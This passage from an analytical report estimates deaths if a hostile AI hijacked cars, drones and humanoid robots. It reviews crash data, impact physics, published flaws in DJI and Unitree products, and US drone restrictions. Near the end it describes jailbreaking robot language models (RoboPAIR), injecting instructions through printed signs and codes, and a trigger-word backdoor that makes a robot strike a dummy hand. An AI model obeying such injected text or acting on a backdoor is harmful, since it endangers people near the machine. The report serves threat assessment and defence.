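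Ordinary crashes kill a much smaller share of the pedestrians they hurt than ramming attacks do. *Walking against traffic and pedestrian injuries in the United Kingdom* reports 44,488 pedestrian casualties, of whom 1,409, or 3.2%, died. The Japanese figures in *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road* work out to 2.6%. A likely reason ordinary crashes are less lethal is that most drivers brake before they hit someone.

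Speed largely determines where a hijacked car would fall between these values. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a Toronto road safety study, cites an analysis of many earlier studies that put the risk of death at 5% for a pedestrian hit by a car at about 30 kilometres an hour (19 miles an hour).

Published figures for the risk of death at 50 kilometres an hour conflict. The Toronto study also cites a source that puts it at more than 80%. But *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre* (Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues, 2010) examined 37 collisions at an average of 49.5 kilometres an hour and found that 24% of the pedestrians died. The sample was small and the speeds ranged from 28 to 93 kilometres an hour, so 24% is a rough figure. However, the patients were severely injured on average, which suggests that the share who die in all collisions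 at such speeds is lower. The 80% figure is therefore hard to believe.

City traffic mostly moves at 50 kilometres an hour or less, so a risk of death of about 10% for each person hit is a reasonable middle value. It is twice the estimate for 30 kilometres an hour, less than half of what Schmucker and colleagues found, and close to the shares of people hit who died in the ramming data.

### Deaths per hijacked car

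The estimate needs three numbers: the share of hijacked cars that hit anyone, the average number of people each of those cars hits, and the share of those people who die. Multiplying them gives the average number of deaths per hijacked car.

The estimate applies to cars whose speed and direction the attacker can already control, so it assumes that the first two conditions in the chain from access to casualties are met. It includes the chance that the brakes intervene or that nobody is nearby. It covers only people outside the car. Passengers could also die in a deliberate crash, but the ramming data don't cover them.

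| | Cars that hit anyone | People hit by each of those cars | Share who die | Deaths per hijacked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 1 | 3% | 0.003 |
| Middle | 25% | 2 | 10% | 0.05 |
| High | 100% | 5.4 | 12% | 0.7 |

The low figure assumes that nine in ten cars stop or get stuck before hitting anyone, that the others hit one person each, and that 3% of those people die, as in the British and Japanese data on ordinary crashes. This might be realistic if emergency braking still stops most of the cars and slows the rest.

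In the middle case, one car in four hits someone. Each of those cars hits two people, fewer than the median of three casualties in the Israeli registry, because the car starts from wherever it is at the time. If each person hit has a 10% risk of death, the result is 0.25 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.05 deaths per car, or one death for every 20 cars.

The high figure is 0.7 deaths per car, the average for ramming attacks in the United States, which killed or injured 5.4 people each, 12% of whom died. The American average is a better basis than the worldwide one, which depends heavily on the Nice attack and on Chinese data that probably miss many minor attacks. One car could kill many more people, as in the Zhuhai attack, but 0.7 is extreme as an average over a whole fleet because every safeguard would have to fail and every car would have to reach people as successfully as a driver who went looking for them.

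The share of cars that hit anyone is the weakest of the three numbers because no dataset measures it, while the other two are based on at least some data. Lowering the share from 25% to 5% reduces the middle figure to 0.01, and raising it to 100% increases the figure to 0.2.

The average number of deaths per attack is a poor description of a typical ramming, but it determines the total for a large number of cars. If 95 cars out of 100 kill nobody and the other five kill one person each, the median is zero but five people die. The worldwide average of 1.8 is still misleading for a fleet, because thousands of cars in ordinary traffic could not reproduce the rare circumstances behind the worst attacks.

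The cars in a fleet share software, so emergency braking would probably work in nearly all of them or in nearly none. The actual result could therefore be far above or far below the middle figure, whatever the size of the fleet.

### Comparison with ordinary road deaths

Ordinary traffic kills many more people than ramming attacks do. The Japanese database recorded 10,233 pedestrian deaths in seven years, or about four a day. Four months of deaths at that rate would equal the worldwide death toll from more than 12 years of ramming attacks in the 2025 Mineta count.

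The same is true even where rammings are unusually common. In Israel, terrorists killed 322 people by all methods between 2009 and 2018, about 32 a year, and Jenkins and Butterworth write that roughly ten times as many die in road accidents. That is nearly one road death a day. Ramming attacks in Israel and the West Bank killed 30 people in the half-century that the 2019 study covers, about as many as die on Israel's roads in five weeks.

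Roughly 40,000 people a year died on US roads in the early 2020s, or about 110 a day. To kill 110 people, an attacker would need to control about 2,200 cars at the middle figure of 0.05 deaths per car, nearly 37,000 at the low figure, and fewer than 200 at the high one.

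## Delivery, consumer and crop-spraying drones

A hijacked drone is usually much less dangerous than a hijacked car. Most civilian drones are camera drones that weigh about a kilogram or less, and the manufacturer's servers normally cannot fly them. Delivery drones are heavy enough to kill someone, and they get their routes from a central system, so an intruder in that system could command many at once. A hijacked crop-spraying drone can release only what its owner put in the tank, though officials worry about what such drones might spread.

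### How a civilian drone is controlled

The pilot of a camera drone sends commands by radio from a handset, typically over a few kilometres. The drone's autopilot, a small onboard computer, turns each command into motor speeds. It also keeps the drone level, holds its position by satellite navigation and, on most models, flies it back to its starting point if the radio link fails. The pilot has no physical connection to the motors like the one a brake pedal gives a car's driver to the brakes.

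A phone or tablet attached to the handset runs the maker's app, which shows the view from the drone's camera. The app also connects to the maker's cloud, which stores the pilot's account and flight records and supplies the drone's software updates. Many autopilots can follow a preplanned route, so an attacker who could change the route or the software wouldn't need to steer the drone.

Geofencing is a software barrier that keeps a drone out of certain areas, such as airports. It relies on a stored map and the drone's estimate of its own position. In January 2025 DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's camera drones, replaced its mandatory barriers in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. Even a mandatory geofence would stop only careless pilots and intruders who can send only ordinary commands, because a hostile software update could delete it.

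### Which drones a server can fly

A delivery drone operator's software assigns each order to a drone, plans the route and keeps the drones apart. Staff watch many drones at once and can tell one to return or land. An intruder in this system could presumably send drones to the wrong places or ground the fleet. Flying them into people would probably also require changing the software on board, as with a robotaxi.

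In December 2024, a software update caused two Amazon delivery drones to fall from more than 150 feet at a test site in Oregon. The update had made their height sensors prone to errors in light rain, so the software registered a landing and switched off the motors in mid-air. Unlike Amazon's previous model, these drones had no physical switches to confirm contact with the ground. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, much as two Waymo cars had hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix.

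Some companies and police forces keep drones in docking stations, weatherproof boxes that charge the drones and let staff launch them over the internet. A server can also send commands to these drones, which are ready to fly at any hour.

A crop-spraying drone normally flies a planned route while its operator stands near the field. Its maker may store the field maps and routes online, but somebody on site has to fill the tank and replace the battery.

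Most consumer drones are switched off at any given moment, often with no battery fitted, so no command can start them. An attacker could still send a hostile update that acts the next time the owner flies. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 drones have such an update and each flies for 20 minutes a week. On average, about 200 of them are in the air at any moment. If the update acted at a set time, it would affect a few hundred drones, or somewhat more at a weekend. If it acted on each drone's next flight, it could eventually affect nearly all of them, but the crashes would be spread over weeks, and many owners would hear about the first ones and stop flying.

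### What security researchers have achieved

Published research has shown that attackers could spy through drones and crash them. No study appears to have used a manufacturer's servers to fly a large number of drones.

In 2018 the security company Check Point found a flaw in the way DJI's websites and apps recognised their users. *DJI Drone Vulnerability* (Vanunu, Barda and Zaikin, 2018) explains that an intruder could have obtained a customer's profile and the flight records, photos and videos the customer had uploaded. If the customer used FlightHub, DJI's service for managing several drones, the intruder could also have watched the live camera picture and the drone's position on a map. Check Point told DJI about the flaw in March and published it in November, after DJI had fixed it. DJI found no evidence that anyone else had used it.

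Fortune (2018) reported that hackers could "potentially gain control of the drones" in this way. Vanunu and colleagues claim only that an intruder could take over accounts and see the data, so the flaw is better evidence of a spying risk than of a hijacking risk. A similar flaw might matter more today, because the current version of FlightHub lets staff launch drones from docking stations and direct them, and an intruder with a manager's account might be able to do the same.

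Five years later, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), researchers in Bochum and Saarbrücken, examined the drones themselves. For *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, they used a program to feed large amounts of random input to three DJI models, which Bitdefender lists as the Mini 2, the Air 2 and the Mavic 2, and watched for failures. They found 16 flaws. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the pilot's phone, and some could make the drone crash in flight. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*, other flaws let a user change the drone's serial number or switch off the signal that authorities use to track drones and their pilots.

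The researchers told DJI about the flaws before publishing. A note in C-UAS Hub's *Security vulnerabilities found in DJI drones* (2023) records that the university first announced that DJI had taken steps towards fixing them, then corrected this to say that DJI had already fixed them. An attacker would have needed access to each pilot's phone, so the flaws were not a quick way to reach a whole fleet. An attacker who controlled the app that all the pilots use would have been much more dangerous.

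More recent work suggests that cheap drones have weaker protection. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) examines the software of three models from the budget brand Holy Stone. It cites earlier studies that found unencrypted commands and exposed video on the brand's drones, and control links that do not verify the sender on other drones. Most such weaknesses help only an attacker within radio range, who can take over one drone or a few. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of drone security, identifies two problems that could affect many more drones. If a maker does not sign its updates, an attacker can run malicious software on the drone. Someone could also tamper with the parts or software during manufacturing, which is hard to detect. The survey does not establish how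 many drones on sale have either problem.

A server flaw let Sammy Azdoufal command thousands of DJI's robot vacuums. The flaw did not affect drones, but it is the best reason to suspect that a maker's cloud could expose many flying drones to hijacking. Even if it had affected them, a drone that was switched off would not have responded to the commands.

### How badly a drone can injure someone

The energy of an impact is half the mass multiplied by the square of the speed. The table uses rounded, typical values.

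| Machine | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small camera drone | 0.25 kg | 15 m/s | About 28 joules |
| Larger camera drone | 1.2 kg | 15 m/s | 135 joules |
| Light delivery drone | 6 kg | 25 m/s | About 1,900 joules |
| Loaded crop-spraying drone | 100 kg | 10 m/s | 5,000 joules |
| Heavy delivery drone | 38 kg | 25 m/s | About 12,000 joules |
| Car | 1,500 kg | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 135,000 joules |

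The car has a thousand times the energy of the larger camera drone. Even this comparison overstates the danger from the drone, because its plastic body bends and breaks on impact.

ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration, measured this effect in 2017. It struck crash-test dummies on the head with a 1.2-kilogram DJI Phantom 3 at about 15 metres per second. By the standards used for car crashes, the risk of a serious head injury was at most 0.03%. A block of wood of the same weight, moving slightly faster, gave a risk of at least 99%. The risk of neck injury was 11% to 13% for the drone and more than 60% for the wood. A dummy is an imperfect substitute for a person and cannot show cuts to the face or eyes, but the difference between the drone and the wood is too large to be a measurement error.

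The FAA's rule on flying over people, in force since 2021, is based on the same reasoning. In two of its categories, a drone must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 15 joules in one category or 34 in the other. A drone can carry more energy than that and still qualify if its body absorbs enough of it. Both categories also prohibit exposed propellers that could cut skin. In 2015, a toddler in England lost an eye to a drone's propeller.

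Small uncrewed aircraft have seriously injured and killed people. At a holiday show in Orlando in December 2024, several of about 500 illuminated drones collided and fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest. He needed heart surgery. The operator had made mistakes in setting up the show, and a single error sent many drones to the wrong positions, which made this a correlated failure. In 2013 a model helicopter killed the 19-year-old man flying it in Brooklyn. Its blades were large and rigid, unlike those of a camera drone.

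Deaths from camera drones hitting people on the ground appear to be extremely rare, so any estimate of how often a hijacked one would kill someone is a guess. If one in ten drones in the air hits somebody, and one in 200 of those people dies, there would be one death per 2,000 flying drones, a hundredth of the middle figure for a hijacked car. In the example of 100,000 drones with a hostile update, of which 200 are flying, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths.

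Nobody has tested how often a heavy delivery drone would kill a person it hit at full speed, but half the time seems a reasonable guess. If one in ten drones hits somebody, that gives 0.05 deaths per drone in flight, the same as the middle figure for a car. However, a drone would rarely hit more than one person, while a car can hit several. The drone would also have to find people outdoors, and they can shelter from it inside almost any building.

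Drones can do more damage by disrupting aviation. Reported sightings of a drone closed London's Gatwick airport for more than a day in December 2018 and affected about 1,000 flights, although no drone hit anything. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a small camera drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft, which landed safely but was out of service for several days.

### Why drones kill so many people in war

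United Nations monitors reported that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon. Many of these drones use the same motors, batteries and radios as civilian ones, which raises the question of whether a hijacked civilian fleet could be as deadly.

Almost all of the people killed by drones in Ukraine are killed by the explosives the drones carry. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, roughly 30,000 times the impact energy of the Phantom 3 in the ASSURE tests. An explosion also throws out fragments that can kill people the drone never touches. Without explosives, a camera drone flown at a person can cause only the kinds of injuries that ASSURE measured.

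If a hostile AI hijacked a million civilian drones, they would still be unarmed. Somebody would have to obtain explosives and fit them to each drone by hand, which would take a large organisation and give the police many chances to notice.

American officials have blurred this distinction. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale in the United States, restricted foreign drones in December 2025 based on a security assessment by several government agencies. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the assessment, which cites the many deaths caused by cheap commercial drones in Ukraine and Gaza. Those deaths are good evidence that an enemy who can prepare drones in advance can turn them into weapons, but poor evidence of what an intruder could do with drones that belong to photographers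 and farmers.

### Crop sprayers

Unlike most civilian aircraft, crop sprayers are built to release a substance over an area. Officials have worried for decades that somebody might use one to spread poison or disease.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closest to trying to spread poison from the air. In the early 1990s it bought a large Russian helicopter and two small remote-controlled ones for this purpose. It crashed the remote-controlled helicopters in trials and never used the large one in an attack. In 1995 the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, without using aircraft. Getting aircraft was one of the easier parts of its plan. It failed to produce nerve gas in large quantities, even though it had trained scientists, plenty of money and its own factory.

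In September 2001 the FAA grounded crop dusters across the United States after investigators learned that one of the 11 September hijackers had asked about such planes at an airfield in Florida. The hijackers are not known to have had any harmful substance to spray from one. The FAA soon lifted the ban, and no attack with a crop duster followed.

A hostile AI could not remotely take over a traditional crop duster, because a pilot sits in the cockpit and usually works mechanical controls. Crop-spraying drones remove that obstacle, which makes officials' old worry about a mass attack seem more urgent. But a hijacked drone holds only what its owner loaded, usually a pesticide or fertiliser meant for that field, and it is empty for most of the year. Pesticides can make people ill, and farmworkers have needed treatment after aircraft sprayed them by mistake. A hijacked drone could do the same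 to people in or near a field, which would be serious for them but far less harmful than a mass attack.

To spray a chemical or biological agent from hijacked drones, somebody would first have to obtain the agent, which is the hard part, and then load it by hand. Hijacking a fleet helps with neither step. A group that could do both could also buy a sprayer, as Aum Shinrikyo bought its helicopters. Controls on dangerous chemicals and pathogens therefore matter most, and making drones harder to hack would add little.

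In a July 2026 proposal, the FCC (2026) wrote that drones able to release aerosols "can carry out mass chemical or biological attacks" on people and the food supply, alone or in a swarm. In that passage, it cited no incident and did not discuss where an attacker would get the chemical or biological agent. The FCC may be right about the drones, but the aircraft is a small part of what such an attack requires.

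Licensing rules mainly govern who may operate a spraying drone. In the United States, a business that sprays crops by drone needs an FAA certificate for agricultural flying and a qualified remote pilot, and the state normally requires a pesticide licence. A drone of 55 pounds or more also needs an exemption from the ordinary rules for small drones. A 2009 European Union directive bans most aerial spraying. These rules make it harder for a stranger to buy and openly operate a sprayer, but they do not stop an intruder from taking over a licensed operator's machine.

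An attacker who already controlled the drones could also ignore a grounding order like the one in 2001. The order would still help because owners could take out the batteries and empty the tanks, which the attacker could not undo through software.

### American restrictions on foreign drones

The assessment behind the FCC's decision warns that foreign drones could allow "remote unauthorized access" or be "disabled at will via software updates", and cites earlier government cybersecurity guidance. Like Ruter's report on the Yutong buses, it gives no case of a maker doing either.

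On 22 December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their most important components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for sale. Models that were already approved can stay on the market, but any new variant needs new approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Owners can keep flying the drones they already own.

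According to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*, the FCC has since exempted toy drones of up to 150 grams without a wifi or mobile connection, drones that the Pentagon has cleared, and drones with enough American content. The last two exemptions run until the start of 2028. A foreign maker can also apply for approval if it has a plan to move production to the United States and the government finds no security risk. On 18 November 2026, *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reported that the FCC had added more.

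Two proposals from July 2026 would stop sales of drone models that already have approval. The first covers nine companies, including the crop-drone maker XAG (sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). The second covers foreign drones that the FCC calls "military-grade", which includes any that weigh 55 pounds or more, spray pesticide, have a thermal camera or laser sensor, or fly in light shows. The second proposal also covers docking stations. Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, reports that three popular DJI models, including the Mini 5 Pro, would go off sale, and that DJI called the plan a "total reversal".

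Some of these categories are more relevant to hijacking than others. Docking stations and swarm systems let one server or ground station fly many drones, and heavy drones can kill people on impact. A laser sensor does not make a small camera drone more dangerous to the people below it, and may help the drone avoid them.

Since 3 September 2026, most foreign drones above 25 kilograms have also carried an additional 100% tariff, and lighter ones generally 25%. The rules may change again, because DJI asked a federal appeals court in February to overturn its listing (DRONELIFE (2026)). DJI and its rival Autel have also asked the FCC to reconsider, which the Pentagon opposed in November (Cole (2026)).

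None of this affects the drones already in use. In *Tariffs put new pressure on agricultural drone industry* (Higgins, 2026), the consultant Alex Ryan says that the vast majority of spray drones working in the United States came from abroad, with China a major source. One Ohio operator who recently replaced his drones chose DJI again because it still made economic sense. The number of foreign drones will therefore fall only as they wear out. As with connected cars, excluding foreign makers also leaves domestic drones as easy to hijack as before.

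## Humanoid and warehouse robots

A hijacked humanoid robot could injure somebody standing next to it, but today's models are too slow and unsteady to kill many people. Industrial arms are much stronger, and most warehouse robots can carry far more, but both usually work behind fences. Researchers have found serious security flaws in humanoids made by Unitree, one of the largest manufacturers. One team says it could take control of any robot of a popular Unitree model over the internet.

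### Size, speed and strength

Unitree's small humanoid, the G1, is 1.3 metres tall and moves at up to 2 metres per second, according to a Unitree brochure (2025). The other G1 figures below come from Unitree's product page. Boston Dynamics (2026) gives the data for its full-size humanoid, Atlas, and the company's *Spot Specifications* gives the data for its robot dog. The last two rows use rounded published figures for a common drive unit (a flat wheeled robot that carries shelves around a warehouse) and a common factory arm.

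| Machine | Mass | Top speed | Lifting capacity | Battery life | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 (small humanoid) | About 35 kg | 2 m/s | 2 to 3 kg per arm | About 2 hours | Laboratories, classrooms, shows |
| Atlas (full-size humanoid) | 90 kg | Not published | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Factories, warehouses |
| Spot (robot dog) | 33.8 kg | 1.6 m/s | About 20 kg on its back | About 90 minutes | Industrial sites |
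| Amazon's early Kiva drive unit | Over 100 kg | 1.3 m/s | About 450 kg | Short charge every hour | Fenced warehouse floors |
| FANUC R-2000iC/210F (industrial arm) | About 1,100 kg | Over 5 m/s at the tip | 210 kg | Mains power | Fenced factory cells |

The arm's base joint turns 120 degrees a second, so at a reach of 2.65 metres its tip moves at a calculated speed of about 5.6 metres per second.

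At top speed the G1 has about 70 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a two-thousandth that of a car at 30 miles an hour. A fall can be worse than a collision. Atlas is 1.9 metres tall, and if its centre of mass is about halfway up, toppling over releases about 800 joules.

### Injuries and deaths

Robots rarely kill people at work, and most of those that do are industrial arms. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, or fewer than two a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of the cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. In South Korea in 2023, a robotic arm crushed a man against a conveyor belt, apparently because it misidentified him as a box of vegetables.

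A robot that shares its workspace with people must use much less force. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification from 2016, lets it clamp a person's face with at most 65 newtons, the skull with 130 and the chest with 140. The limit for a brief blow to the chest is twice as high. These limits are close to the point where contact starts to hurt, so a robot can exceed them without causing an injury.

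The G1's legs can easily exceed them. Its knee motor delivers up to 90 newton-metres, and its lower leg is about 0.3 metres long, so the foot can push with around 300 newtons. Its arms are much weaker. Unitree tells users to keep people at a safe distance from the robot.

The most serious claim about a humanoid's strength comes from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, filed against it in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that tests recorded a force 20 times the pain threshold, which he estimates is more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance, and called his claims falsehoods that it would discredit in court.

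Gruendel's numbers are physically plausible, though perhaps a little high. Twenty times the 130-newton limit for the skull is 2,600 newtons. In laboratory tests, skulls have broken at roughly 2,000 newtons at the side of the head and 4,000 at the forehead. A blow of 2,600 newtons could fracture a skull, but it is not twice the force required. To reach that figure, he would have to have used a higher pain threshold.

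The publicly reported injuries from humanoids and robot dogs are minor. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid that was copying a man's movements kicked and hurt an engineer, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, reports that an out-of-control robot injured someone's foot and that a robot dog slammed into children at a Beijing conference. Nobody seems to keep statistics on such accidents, so there are probably many more.

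No humanoid is known to have killed anyone, so any estimate of deaths per hijacked robot is a guess. If one in ten switched-on humanoids hits somebody, and one in a hundred of those people dies, there would be one death per 1,000 robots, a fiftieth of the middle figure for a hijacked car. The rate could be several times higher for a heavy model such as Atlas.

### Chasing, stairs, doors and falls

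A G1 at full speed is faster than a person walking briskly, but someone who jogs at 3 metres per second gains 60 metres on it every minute. A small child or a person who uses a walking frame might not get away. Humanoids built or tuned for racing are faster. At a robot sports event in Beijing in August 2025, a Unitree H1 ran 1,500 metres at an average of 3.8 metres per second, and later machines have run faster. But a running track has no furniture, kerbs or other people in the way. A robot that chases somebody through a crowd also has to recognise that person again whenever someone blocks its view.

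The Italian column *39C3, il kit di sviluppo per Skynet* (ZEUS News, 2026) says that the cheapest G1 has no autonomy and that a person has to steer it with a handset, because it lacks the powerful computer that fits into the chest of the research version. A hostile AI would therefore have to steer each of these robots over a network, using the robot's camera to see.

Many humanoids can climb stairs in demonstrations, but they have to place each foot accurately, and one misstep can make them fall down the stairs. Robot dogs climb stairs better because they have four legs and a lower centre of mass. Warehouse drive units cannot climb steps at all.

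A closed door is also a good defence. The basic G1 has no moving fingers to turn a knob with. American accessibility rules allow ordinary interior doors that take up to 22 newtons of force to push open, slightly more than the weight one of the robot's arms can hold. It could lean on the door with its whole body, but it might fall through when the door opens. Atlas is strong enough to open most doors but would have difficulty finding and working an unfamiliar handle.

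Humanoid robots have quickly become better at getting up after a fall. In 2025 researchers at the University of Illinois trained a G1 to stand up from its back or its front, even on grass and snow. This doesn't help a robot that has broken a joint or got stuck under a table. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid reportedly lost its connection to the remote control and thrashed on the floor while staff struggled to stop it (Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026)). It could have hurt somebody who bent over it, but it stayed in one place.

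An accident in May 2025 shows that some humanoids lack anything like a robotaxi's minimal risk condition. During a test, a Unitree H1 moved so violently that it knocked over the computer controlling it, and staff regained control only by cutting the power. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes the movements to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot, although the entry's headline calls the incident an "attack".

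### Taking over robots from nearby

Most public research on humanoid security concerns Unitree, largely because its robots are available and cheap enough for researchers to buy. The lack of similar findings about other makers is therefore poor evidence that their robots are safer.

In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Unitree robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave an attacker complete access to two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The researchers said one infected robot could infect others within range, but the example attack they published only restarts a robot. The flaw affected several models because they share software, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from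 Spain's cybersecurity agency.

Unitree stopped answering the two researchers in July 2025, two months after they first wrote to it. Nine days after they publicly disclosed their findings, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

A wider audit of the G1 followed the same month. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that Unitree had stored the same secret keys in every robot, so keys extracted from one worked on all of them. NHTSA warns carmakers against this practice. They also found that the robot sent data, including battery and joint status, to servers in China every five minutes. In their summary they call the G1 a "covert surveillance node", but they could not confirm that it uploaded sound or pictures.

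The audit's other main claim, that a G1 could serve as a base for attacking its maker, is weaker. The researchers ran an AI hacking agent on the robot, and it listed possible ways into Unitree's servers. The servers rejected an anonymous login, and the researchers did not try the next method, for ethical reasons. Alias Robotics developed the agent and employs the lead researcher, so it had a commercial interest in an impressive result. The researchers still rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, which contradicts the audit's main finding.

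In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws in the G1 EDU, the research version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. From Bluetooth range, he took over the computer that controls the robot's movements, and the attack could spread from one robot to the next. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that he tested this only on two robots in one room. Such an attack might spread quickly through a laboratory or an exhibition hall, but it would not spread far among owners who each have one robot.

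Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the part of the problem in its cloud service about two months after Laflamme's report and paid him a reward, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. The flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists software up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says a version released on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

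The same article describes three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi could steer it without logging in, and INCIBE knew of no fix.

### Taking over robots through the internet

Qu, Xu and Xiao of the security company Darknavy reported the only known attack on humanoids that could have reached a whole fleet. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented at a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2025, they said that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, watch through its camera, use its speaker and run their own software on it.

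This is their own account, and it is unclear how many robots were online or whether Unitree has since fixed the flaw. Other research makes the claim more believable. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the longer version of the audit, found that the program that handles the G1's updates also receives commands from the company's servers. The vacuum flaw Azdoufal found was also in a cloud service and gave him access to about 6,700 robots (SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*).

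Qu and colleagues could also take control of a G1 through the radio link to its handset. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree told them it could fix this flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so existing robots will stay vulnerable to someone within radio range. The team spent two weeks working out how Unitree protects the robot's movement software, then changed it to make a G1 punch a test dummy hard in response to a spoken code word. This is the closest a humanoid has come to meeting the first two conditions for a fleet attack, although the team demonstrated the punch and the cloud takeover separately.

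In two other demonstrations, a hijacked humanoid moved at a target. At the Geekcon security contest in Shanghai in 2025, researchers took over a robot with spoken commands. That robot then passed the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that was not connected to the network. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that the second takeover took minutes, and that a robot walked up to a dummy on stage and hit it. Qu also hijacked a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter from Yicai, the news outlet that published Qiao's article. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

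These demonstrations prove that an intruder can control a humanoid's movements, which is more than most car hackers have achieved. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous a hijacked humanoid would be, because the target was a dummy that could not move away and everyone present expected the attack.

| Disclosed | Machine | Range | Demonstrated | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Unitree G1, H1, Go2, B2 | Bluetooth | Restarting a robot | Unitree announced fixes that month |
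| 2025 (Geekcon) | Humanoid | Voice, short-range radio | Two robots; a blow to a dummy | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Unitree G1 | Internet | Full access to a robot | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Unitree G1 | Handset radio | Remote steering | Only in new hardware |
| August 2026 | Unitree G1 EDU | Bluetooth | Spread between two robots in one room | Cloud fixed in July; new software unverified |
| August 2026 (Black Hat) | Unitree Go2 | Sight and hearing | A changed task, including a jump at a person | Unclear |

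Robot makers also seem slow to repair flaws in general. In December 2026 a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference published a database of known flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the group found confirmed fixes for only half of 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety, but that figure is not a count of attacks.

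### Tricking the language model

Some robots use a language model to turn a request into a plan, so an attacker can change what the robot does by misleading the model. One method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. A system called RoboPAIR writes such prompts and revises them until one works. In tests it made robots block emergency exits and deliberately collide with people, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

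A robot is harder to jailbreak than a chatbot. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) points out that the model must also produce commands the robot's body can execute, and many simple attempts fail at that point.

An attacker can sometimes give a robot instructions in print instead of talking to it. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, showed that a robot's model can treat misleading text on a sign or poster as an instruction (*Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots*, 2026). At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 did something similar with a Unitree Go2 robot dog that ran on Google's Gemini Robotics models. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team used only the robot's ordinary camera and microphone. In one demonstration, the team used a printed code to instruct it to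 find a person in black shoes, run up and jump.

BT6 also found that a software command could switch off the Go2's obstacle avoidance, so hostile software could disable it. The team found a function whose name suggests attacking people, but the name is weak evidence of what the function does.

All these attacks trick a well-behaved model, but a hostile AI controlling the robot would not need to be tricked. An experiment at Binghamton University in New York comes closer to that case. Researchers planted a backdoor in the model itself, so that a trigger word made a robot bring a plastic knife down on a dummy hand instead of an apple (Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). Nothing about the model looked suspicious until someone used the trigger. A company that bought such a model from a supplier could install it in every robot it sells.

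The usual defence is to have another program check the plan before the robot acts. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes one called RoboGuard, which turns safety rules into formal logic for the scene in front of the robot and tests the plan against them. The Binghamton team built a checker that also considers earlier steps. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medicine in it. Both checkers also use a language model, which should be different from the one that wrote the plan.

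### Warehouse robots behind fences

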